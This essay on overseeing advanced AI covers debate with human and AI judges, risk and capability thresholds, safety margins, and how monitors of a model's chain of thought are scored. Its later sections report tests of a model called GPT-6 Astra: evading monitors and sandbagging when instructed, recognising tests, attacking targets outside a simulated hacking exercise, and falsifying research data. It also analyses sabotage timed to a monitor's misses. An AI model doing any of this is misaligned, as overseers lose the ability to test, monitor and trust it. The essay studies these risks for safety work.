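Most valuable work can't be scored by fixed rules, so somebody has to judge it. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that an honest debater can convince the judge that a claim is false, even when the judge couldn't have spotted the error alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compared how often judges were right before and after a debate. It used both people and weaker models as judges, and tried giving each case to several judges, where earlier experiments had used one. People's accuracy improved, most of all where their confidence was low. The weaker models had mixed results. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, which removed more than a third of its errors. Claude Sonnet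 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, which increased its errors by over 40%.

Neither change is conclusive. If debate had no effect, a difference as large as GPT-5.2's would occur about 4% of the time, and one as large as Claude's about 7%. By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concluded that debate does help, so the benefit may depend on the judge and the set-up.

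Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. A debater who exploits a bias they all share might cut each judge's accuracy to 40%, and the majority would be right only 32% of the time.

Both AI judges were already right about 85% of the time before the debate, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges facing questions far beyond their ability. The researchers also needed to know the right answers to score the judges. In mathematics, Lean can formally check a solution to a problem that no person has solved. Before publishing such a solution, researchers could ask judges to assess written arguments for and against the conjecture, then use the solution to score the judges' answers.

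### A limit "relative to people"

OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. To apply these limits, somebody would have to decide which people to compare AI with, and on which tasks. In mathematics, AI passed the average adult long ago and, if Gowers is right, has now reached the level of top researchers. A limit based on all of humanity working together would allow much more capable systems.

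OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ", but perplexity doesn't usefully measure how far a model's ability is from a human's. People are bad at guessing the exact next token, and language models overtook them at it years ago, well before those models could do most office work. IQ can't measure far beyond human ability either, because a score reflects a person's rank in a population, with 15 points for each standard deviation. The highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and no human population is large enough to include someone with an IQ of 250.

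The forum post *General capability* raises the same difficulty for benchmarks in general. If scores only rank models, nobody can say whether a model is twice as far ahead of people as its predecessor was.

Suppose, all the same, that researchers agreed on a scale. Let P be the ability of people without AI tools, M_n the ability of the nth generation of AI, and d the largest lead allowed. If people work alone, the rule is

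M_n ≤ P + d

and AI progress stops at a fixed ceiling unless people themselves improve. If people may use the previous generation of AI, and are about as capable as that AI when they do, the rule becomes

M_n ≤ M_{n−1} + d

and after n generations ability can be as high as M_0 + n × d, with no ceiling at all. If d were ten points on Epoch's index and a new generation arrived every six months, AI could gain 20 points a year. Epoch's recent estimate of actual progress is 14, so the rule would restrain nobody.

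The best argument for a relative limit is that control depends on the gap between a system and its overseers. A model that nobody could supervise today might be manageable in ten years, when people have better tools and more practice. A fixed ceiling would either forbid that model forever or be so high that it permitted dangerous systems now. A relative limit would also give companies a reason to invest in oversight, because better oversight would let them build more capable models. The mathematicians' backlog supports this view, because the problem there is more that people can't keep up with the model than that it is brilliant.

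The strongest objection is that people with AI tools may perform well without being in control of them. A chess player who copies a program's moves plays as well as the program but may not understand any of them. Comparing their play would show no gap, even though the player isn't supervising the program. If the limit on AI is based on what such people can do, it could rise because of tools they can't check. Leaving the tools out would set a limit that AI may already have passed in mathematics.

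A narrower version of the proposal is easier to defend. It would define the distance between a system and the people responsible for approving its work as the share of its serious errors they miss when using only tools whose reliability outsiders have tested. If reviewers missed 5% of the errors in one model's proofs and 20% of those in its successor's, the distance would have grown in a way that matters for control, regardless of either model's IQ. The proof checker Lean could identify the errors in proofs. For most other work, testers would have to plant errors, and reviewers would probably find those easier to catch than the mistakes of a system that understood the work better than the testers did.

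## Choosing where a threshold goes

Even if reviewers could measure the share of a system's serious errors they miss, somebody would still have to decide whether 5% or 20% is too high. The same problem arises with a score on a hacking test or a time horizon in hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from the harm. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. It then describes how a model could lead to that harm and works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Those capabilities become the capability threshold, and testers look for a score that indicates whether a model has reached it.

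Other industries often skip the later steps and compare a risk estimate directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for this. There have been few incidents to learn from, and knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. They would therefore use the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, but not as the only basis for it. Stating the risk limit still helps, because it puts biological and hacking risks on one scale and makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its results, that the risk was acceptable all along.

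### From tolerable harm to a test score

Suppose a regulator is worried about biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. It decides to tolerate a yearly probability of 0.001, or one such attack in a thousand years. All the figures in this example are assumptions. The yearly risk is roughly

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

With 50 attempts a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of success for each, the yearly risk without AI is 0.0005. A model that tripled the chance of success would raise the risk to 0.0015, which is above the limit. The regulator can allow at most a doubling, to 0.001.

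To turn "a doubling" into an ability, the regulator needs a threat scenario. Suppose an attack has five stages, from the first idea to the release, and an untrained group has a 10% chance of getting through each one. Its chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A model doubles that chance if it raises the group's chance at one stage to 20%, or at every stage to only 11.5%.

The two cases need tests of very different sizes. Testers could give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble one stage, and let half of them use the model. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 people in each group, but detecting a rise to 11.5% would take about 6,800 in each. A capability threshold applied to each stage separately would probably miss a model that helped a little with everything, so the regulator should also set a limit on the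 combined effect.

### What a tenfold error does

Nobody knows how many groups attempt such attacks or how often they would succeed. A tenfold error in either estimate is enough to change the decision.

| Attempts per year | Chance of success without AI | Risk without AI | Risk after a threefold increase | Compared with a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | The model takes the risk over the limit |
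| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | Well below the limit |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | Well below the limit |
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Over the limit even without AI |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Over the limit even without AI |

If either input is really ten times lower, a model could make attacks 20 times as likely to succeed before the risk reached the limit. If either is ten times higher, no restriction on AI could bring the risk below the limit. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the low figures. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking a different person about each stage so that nobody estimates the total. But splitting up the estimate compounds any error the assessors share. If all five put their stage at half the true figure, the product will be 1/32 of the true figure.

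The result also depends on whether the limit applies to the total risk or to the increase. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase when AI worsens a danger that already exists. In the example, the increase is 0.0015 − 0.0005 = 0.001, which equals the limit. The model would therefore comply if the limit applied to the increase, but not if it applied to the total risk of 0.0015.

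Limiting the increase requires a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two possible baselines. A company can compare its model with the tools available in a fixed year, or with whatever is available now. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before, twelve models will triple it. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can hold back a careful company after a careless rival has released an equally dangerous model. The careful company then loses customers and may prevent little harm.

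The regulator must also decide how many risks and companies share the limit. If biology, hacking and loss of control each get a limit of 0.001, the total allowed is about 0.003. If five companies may each add that much, the total rises to about 0.015. Koessler and colleagues report that American rocket regulators once set a separate limit for each of three launch hazards and later replaced them with a single limit on the combined risk. A shared limit for AI would also have to cover the combined risk, and companies would have to agree on how to divide the allowed risk among themselves.

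### The safety margin

A developer that acts only when a model tests at the danger level will probably be too late, because tests miss some ability, models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. A simple formula for the level at which it should start to act is

warning level = danger level / (e × 2^((t + s)/d))

Here e is the factor by which better elicitation would raise the measured result, t is the time between tests, s is the time needed to put safeguards in place, and d is the time the measured ability takes to double.

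Suppose a 40-hour time horizon is dangerous. Better tools could raise the measured horizon by half, so e is 1.5. The company tests every three months, needs three months to prepare safeguards, and sees horizons double every four months. Then

warning level = 40 / (1.5 × 2^(6/4)) ≈ 9.4 hours

The company could raise the warning level by testing more often or preparing earlier.

| Situation | Warning level |
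|---|---|
| The example above | 9.4 hours |
| Tests every month | 13.3 hours |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 15.9 hours |
| Tests every six months | 5.6 hours |
| Horizons double every two months | 3.3 hours |

If a company stopped development at the warning level until its safeguards were ready, its warning level would also be 15.9 hours, because its models would not improve in the meantime. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, includes a stop of this kind, in which the developer halts frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities. The template also requires a new evaluation every six months, or sooner if a model uses four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the last one evaluated. The compute trigger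 helps when progress speeds up, because models would then improve more between tests held on a fixed schedule.

With the example's numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol would already have triggered the warning, since METR's estimate for it was 11.3 hours even with cheating counted as failure. But METR's interval for an early Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes both the warning level and the danger level. From that measurement alone, the developer couldn't tell whether to carry on, prepare safeguards or stop. A rule could require the developer to act on the upper end of the interval. That would flag more harmless models, but it would also give companies a reason to pay for the long tasks that more precise tests need.

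### Numbers and words

Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains this as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely connected to harm than computing power. Most of these thresholds are verbal descriptions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists six companies' thresholds as of May 2025. Where a company had several levels, the table shows the one closest to the shared concern about AI helping people without expert knowledge.

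| Company | Who receives help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Non-experts | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A group with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | No baseline in the wording |
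| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Existing tools, including other models |
| Microsoft | People with medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" | Tools and information available now |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |

The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each company must use its own judgement. If 10% of novices in a trial succeed at a task without the model and 18% succeed with it, one company could call the difference significant and another modest, and both could choose the word after seeing the result. The risk calculation gives the word a definition. If the limit allows attacks to become at most twice as likely to succeed, help is significant when it doubles the chance of success. This definition depends on the accuracy of the figures used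 in the calculation, but outsiders can at least dispute those figures.

A few companies have published numerical thresholds. Magic, which builds AI for programming, promised in 2024 to introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. METR's template lists a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Magic's threshold was close to what a leading model scored at the time. The 2025 framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests, such as those about biological weapons.

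Both thresholds are easy to check, but neither is based on an estimate of harm. Scores on programming problems are a rough guide to general ability and are little help in judging a model's ability in biology. The xAI threshold measures a safeguard, so a very capable model can stay below it by refusing forbidden requests. A persistent attacker can also rephrase a request and try again. If a model answered 5% of forbidden requests at random, someone who tried 20 wordings would get at least one answer 64% of the time.

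A threshold set as a benchmark score is harder to reinterpret than one described in words, but it goes out of date sooner because developers can train towards the benchmark or exhaust it. A description such as "enabling a novice to make a weapon" will describe a danger for as long as weapons exist. METR's template combines a description of the danger in words with two kinds of score, which the developer is meant to publish beside it. The first is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. The template leaves the values blank.

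If building a weapon requires correcting a failed laboratory procedure, a model that can't help with that, even after a serious effort to elicit the ability, probably can't help someone build the whole weapon. A model that can help with it may still fail at the other steps. A low score on a necessary skill is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Numerical thresholds work well for clearing weak models, but stronger models need closer study and some judgement.

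*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate expert support for numerical thresholds. The survey asked 379 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges averaged 0.62, with 32% of answers neutral. Respondents agreed more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56) and that the people who set it should be able to justify it (1.42). A threshold stated in words could meet both requirements if it came with an agreed test and a published argument.

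### The cost of setting a line too low or too high

A line set too low restricts harmless models, and one set too high lets dangerous models through. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of restricting it if it is harmless, and H the expected harm from leaving it unrestricted if it is dangerous. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pH. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

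p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a delay costs $2 billion and a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which makes H $100 billion. The company should then delay any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. At that level, 49 out of 50 alarms would be false, but the rule would still be worth having. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible.

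The sum is easy to bias because C includes more than the company's lost revenue. A delay can hold up medical research, tools for defending networks and safety work that needs a capable model. It can also let a less careful rival take the lead. Karnofsky warns that premature rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly may mean tolerating high risk. Companies can also be too strict of their own accord. Koessler and colleagues noticed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely that was. An ability could then trigger restrictions even if attackers had no access to the model or society had good defences.

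Much of the conflict disappears if different thresholds trigger different responses. If extra tests cost $5 million and would reveal the danger in time to prevent it, they are worth running, by the same formula, when the chance of danger exceeds 0.005%. A low threshold could trigger those tests and a higher one could stop development. The experts' answers fit this pattern. They strongly agreed that a company should examine a model further before deployment if it exceeded a risk threshold (1.49), but were evenly balanced on an automatic ban (0.00). Support was higher for a pause than for a ban, at 0.83, when a model had passed a capability threshold and the company could not provide adequate safeguards.

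### When abilities arrive suddenly

The case for an early threshold is stronger if abilities arrive suddenly. When danger grows gradually, any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a small error matters little because a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below. If a dangerous ability appears all at once, the right threshold is much clearer in hindsight, but nobody knows it in advance, and a model could become dangerous without reaching a threshold set slightly too high.

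The margin formula assumes steady doubling, so it protects poorly against jumps. One model might have a horizon of 8 hours and its successor 45 hours, crossing both the warning level and the danger level between tests. Allowing for an extra fivefold jump would lower the warning level in the first example from 9.4 hours to 1.9, far below what leading models can already do, and a margin large enough for every plausible surprise would restrict almost everything.

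METR's template deals with this by moving part of the decision ahead of training. Before a developer trains its leading model further, it must show, using test results and trends from smaller training runs, that the next step will not take the model past a dangerous level without the matching safeguards. An outside organisation must approve this safety case. The approach should work well for abilities that improve predictably, but it offers little protection against the kind of jump Pachocki describes in mathematics.

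In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki also expects today's methods of auditing a model's alignment to become less reliable as log-perplexity approaches 0.68 to 0.70, and models to recognise tests and training more often. Testers might then miss more of what a model can do, so they would need a larger margin but be less able to judge how large it should be. For example, if e rose from 1.5 to 3, the 9.4-hour warning level would fall to 4.7 hours.

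The method that Koessler and colleagues recommend cannot turn Pachocki's forecast of 0.68 to 0.70 into a limit, because no threat scenario connects that score to a probability of harm. Pachocki can reply that the method covers only dangers people have already imagined, and Koessler and colleagues accept that a complete list of dangers is extremely difficult to make. A general limit on capability could guard against dangers nobody has imagined. Companies would be setting that limit because nobody knows what comes next, so they should treat it as a temporary stopping point for new tests and move it once they know what models at that level can do.

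### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

The example's limit of 0.001 a year was loose by the standards of other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Those limits apply to particular hazards, such as transporting dangerous substances, so they don't transfer directly to the worldwide risk of a biological attack. Even without AI, the assumed risk of such an attack is 500 times the loosest of these limits.

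Regulators in other fields have set limits by using the risks people accept in daily life, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Each method is hard to apply to AI. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, but the victim of an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped create it. Limits in the industries available to copy differ by a factor of 100,000. Cost-benefit analysis has to put a value on scientific advances, and Koessler and colleagues point out that company revenue may leave out much of that value. The experts supported expert opinion, copying and cost-benefit analysis almost equally, at about 0.6 each, and were neutral about using the risks of daily life (−0.02).

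Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the limit, because regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy when the harm falls on people outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, agrees at least in part, writing that the final decision on acceptable risk needs public debate and suitable institutions. The experts firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected those set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

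Respondents also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54). When asked whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, those in the private sector averaged −0.08 and the others 0.70. The private-sector group was small, and Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the paper that recommends deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, so the questions may reflect that paper's way of dividing up the problem.

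Amodei claims that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to improve the industry's standards. Mowshowitz considers even those standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei may be right, but his company depends on the answer, which is a good reason to let someone else set the limit.

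Anthropic's CEO has proposed legislation that would let authorities block a model if it posed a risk society could not accept or reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The first power depends on a risk threshold and the second on a capability threshold, so lawmakers would need some way to keep the two consistent.

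A public body could choose the tolerable risk and leave experts to estimate which abilities would exceed it. The experts would still have a lot of power, because a tenfold change in the assumed number of attempts can reverse the decision even if the official limit stays the same. Karnofsky suggests that critics of early safety frameworks should focus less on their lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise the frameworks and whether they resolve the questions left open. Each revision of a threshold should include the assumed number of attempts, the chance of success and the safety margin. Outsiders could then check whether a company changed its threshold because of new evidence or because its latest model was about to cross it.

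## Showing that safeguards are sufficient

A developer whose model reaches a threshold has to show that its safeguards match the danger. For a threshold on biological weapons, the safeguards are fairly specific, such as filters that block certain questions and security that prevents theft of the weights. A limit on general capability needs a broader condition, because nobody knows which abilities a model beyond it would have. In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki makes better monitoring the condition for passing the first limit.

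A monitor is usually a second AI model that reviews the first one's writing and actions and alerts people to anything suspicious. It doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches. A monitor that couldn't check a 50-page proof can still understand a note that sets out a plan to fake a step. Monitoring can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, which makes it a sensible condition for a limit meant to guard against unforeseen abilities. It can't be the only condition, though, because a thief who has copied a model's weights will run the model without the monitor.

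### How testers score a monitor

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations for measuring it. In each one a model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and testers compare the answer with what they know to be true. They obtain that knowledge in three ways:

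- In intervention tests, they change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint that points to one answer. If the model then picks that answer more often, the monitor should find signs of the hint's influence.
- In process tests, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes, such as one that requires certain theorems. Experts list the routes beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
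- In outcome tests, they can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

Testers also vary what the monitor sees. It may get only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

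A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheats and clears 90 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. This measure avoids the flaw in R-Judge's F1 score, which rewarded a program for always answering "unsafe".

But g-mean² treats misses and false alarms as equally important, which rarely suits real use. Suppose a model completes a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. The monitor above would catch 80 of those cases but raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. If it cleared 99.99% of honest tasks, it would raise only about 100 false alarms, and 44% of its alarms would be real. This change would turn a useless monitor into a practical one but raise its score only from 0.72 to 0.80.

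Chance also affects intervention tests. OpenAI's testers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Even if the hint has no effect, the model will by chance choose the hinted answer more often in the hinted runs on roughly half the problems. The monitor loses marks on these problems for missing an influence that never existed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) corrects for this by using 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect and scoring the monitor on the other 12. The correction overturned a finding that a model's deliberate underperformance became harder to detect during a long reinforcement learning run. The model had almost stopped underperforming, and the fall in the monitor's score was mostly noise.

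A well-behaved model may end up with no monitorability score, because Guan and colleagues leave out an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the problems show a positive effect, and other results if there are fewer than three examples of the behaviour. Those minimums are reasonable for a research chart, but a legal condition would need far more data. A monitor that caught three out of three bad cases could, at 95% confidence, have a true catch rate as low as 37%.

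A chain of thought can be monitorable without recording every step. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a step the monitor can fill in. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took a simpler approach, using a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored well. This method needs no examples of misbehaviour, so it also works on models that rarely misbehave. But it measures how a model reasons by default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that it can't replace tests in which the model tries to evade the monitor.

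### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the 2025 tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that could see only actions and answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor, probably because they wrote down more of what determined the result. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped, especially when it could read the chain of thought.

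Larger models do more computation before writing each token, so more of their thinking can happen where no monitor can read it. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing and sometimes means a slight loss of ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If the tax is real, companies will be reluctant to accept it unless their competitors do too, which is a good argument for a shared rule.

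Follow-up questions helped too. Testers asked models whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. The replies alone were less useful, because models revealed more in their reasoning than they admitted to the user.

OpenAI also followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, though it cautioned that much larger runs might cause one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) gives a reason for caution by distinguishing a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model that can't carry out a hard plan without writing it down will leave evidence even if it would prefer not to, but a model that writes out its reasoning only from habit could stop after a change in training.

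### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, less than nine months after those tests, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that leave out evidence the monitor needs. Much of the gap closes when the two models reason at similar length, though not in every test. Astra's actions on their own were easier to interpret than Sol's, but monitors that could see everything still generally did worse on Astra.

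Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding detection when testers told it to. It did not appear able to hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. But that category has grown. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, suggest that without a chain of thought, Astra may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

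OpenAI has not established why Astra has greater control over its chain of thought, but is fairly confident that the model's looped Transformer architecture did not cause it. Looped Transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything, and Astra's use of them had worried outside experts. According to Fortune (2026), several were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard.

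The company released Astra anyway, because its tests suggested that the model broke rules less often. In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model write the final turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the two models would be equally bad only if it caught just 42% of Astra's. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, since Astra's actions were easier to read and highly destructive ones tend to be obvious. A smaller drop could still account for part of the improvement.

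### Models that recognise a test

Any test of behaviour assumes that the model would act the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. When Apollo tested Astra a year later, the model voiced such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Apollo had only three days with Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

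These percentages count only what a model writes down. A model that stops mentioning tests may no longer notice them, or may notice them without saying so. The second possibility is more concerning for Astra, whose chains of thought are shorter.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it recognized that nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence about real use. This is not very reassuring, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models mistook parts of a real environment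 for a simulation before exceeding their permitted limits.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed staff coding tasks, a judge comparing a replayed turn with the original picked the replayed one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. On tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than the comparison across all tasks, though it can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in their reasoning.

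A model can also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers who see only a wrong answer can't easily tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to give the right one. The chain of thought may reveal which, but when OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra usually sandbags, and the AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. Still, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that it falls below a capability threshold. Testers can check for sandbagging by training the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps, it may have been underperforming on purpose.

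### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that testers have a perfectly realistic test and the model passes every time. If its true failure rate is p, and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
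|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1,500 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | about 550 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The 54,218 trials are OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. None was flagged at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions in a broader misaligned plan. The calculation assumes that the monitor would have detected every such action. If it would have detected only half, the highest plausible rate doubles to about 1 in 9,000.

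Apollo's work shows how much the result depends on the test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate with that explanation, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo observed without it. A developer who had tested only with the explanation would have confidently and badly underestimated the failure rate for users who don't provide one. Even without the explanation, a small test would probably have missed the problem. At a failure rate of 0.17%, 100 runs have an 84% chance of producing no failures.

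Evaluation awareness reduces the number of trials that count. If a model recognises a share a of the trials and behaves perfectly in those, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)n)

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises half of them as tests, its highest plausible failure rate in cases it doesn't recognise as tests is about 1 in 500. If it recognises 99% of the trials, that rate is about 1 in 10. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no information about how it behaves in such cases.

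Tests also tend to be shorter than real work. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step will do so in 0.05% of five-step tests and in 39% of 5,000-step jobs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before allowing limited use again.

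### Building and attacking a safety case

No single test can supply enough proof, so a developer has to combine different kinds of evidence. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who would have to explain why a system was safe enough to develop further or to deploy.

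A safety case starts with a precise claim. Suppose that the company that built Larch wants to give it a million research tasks, and claims that the expected number of serious acts of sabotage that nobody notices is below 0.01. Its argument is that Larch hardly ever attempts sabotage and that the monitor catches nearly every attempt. Its evidence is 30,000 clean trials, which limit the rate of attempts to 1 in 10,000, and a test in which the monitor caught 96 of 100 planted attempts. The expected number of unnoticed acts could then be as high as

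tasks × attempt rate × share missed = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.04 = 4

This is 400 times the claimed limit. With the same monitor, the company would need 12 million clean trials to support its claim. It could instead make a smaller claim, since the existing evidence would support a trial of 2,500 tasks, and use that trial to gather more realistic data.

Critics should then try to refute the argument. They might point out that the calculation treats attempts and misses as independent. If Larch attempts sabotage only when it expects the monitor to miss it, the monitor could catch far fewer than 96% of attempts, and up to 100 acts could go unnoticed. The company might reply with evidence that Larch can't predict the monitor's mistakes, or put Larch in an environment where sabotage would do little damage. A safety case is most useful when it exposes weak assumptions like this one. A developer that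 wants to proceed has little reason to look for them, so the critics should include outsiders. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to attack the safety cases of models near his proposed limit before anyone uses those models.

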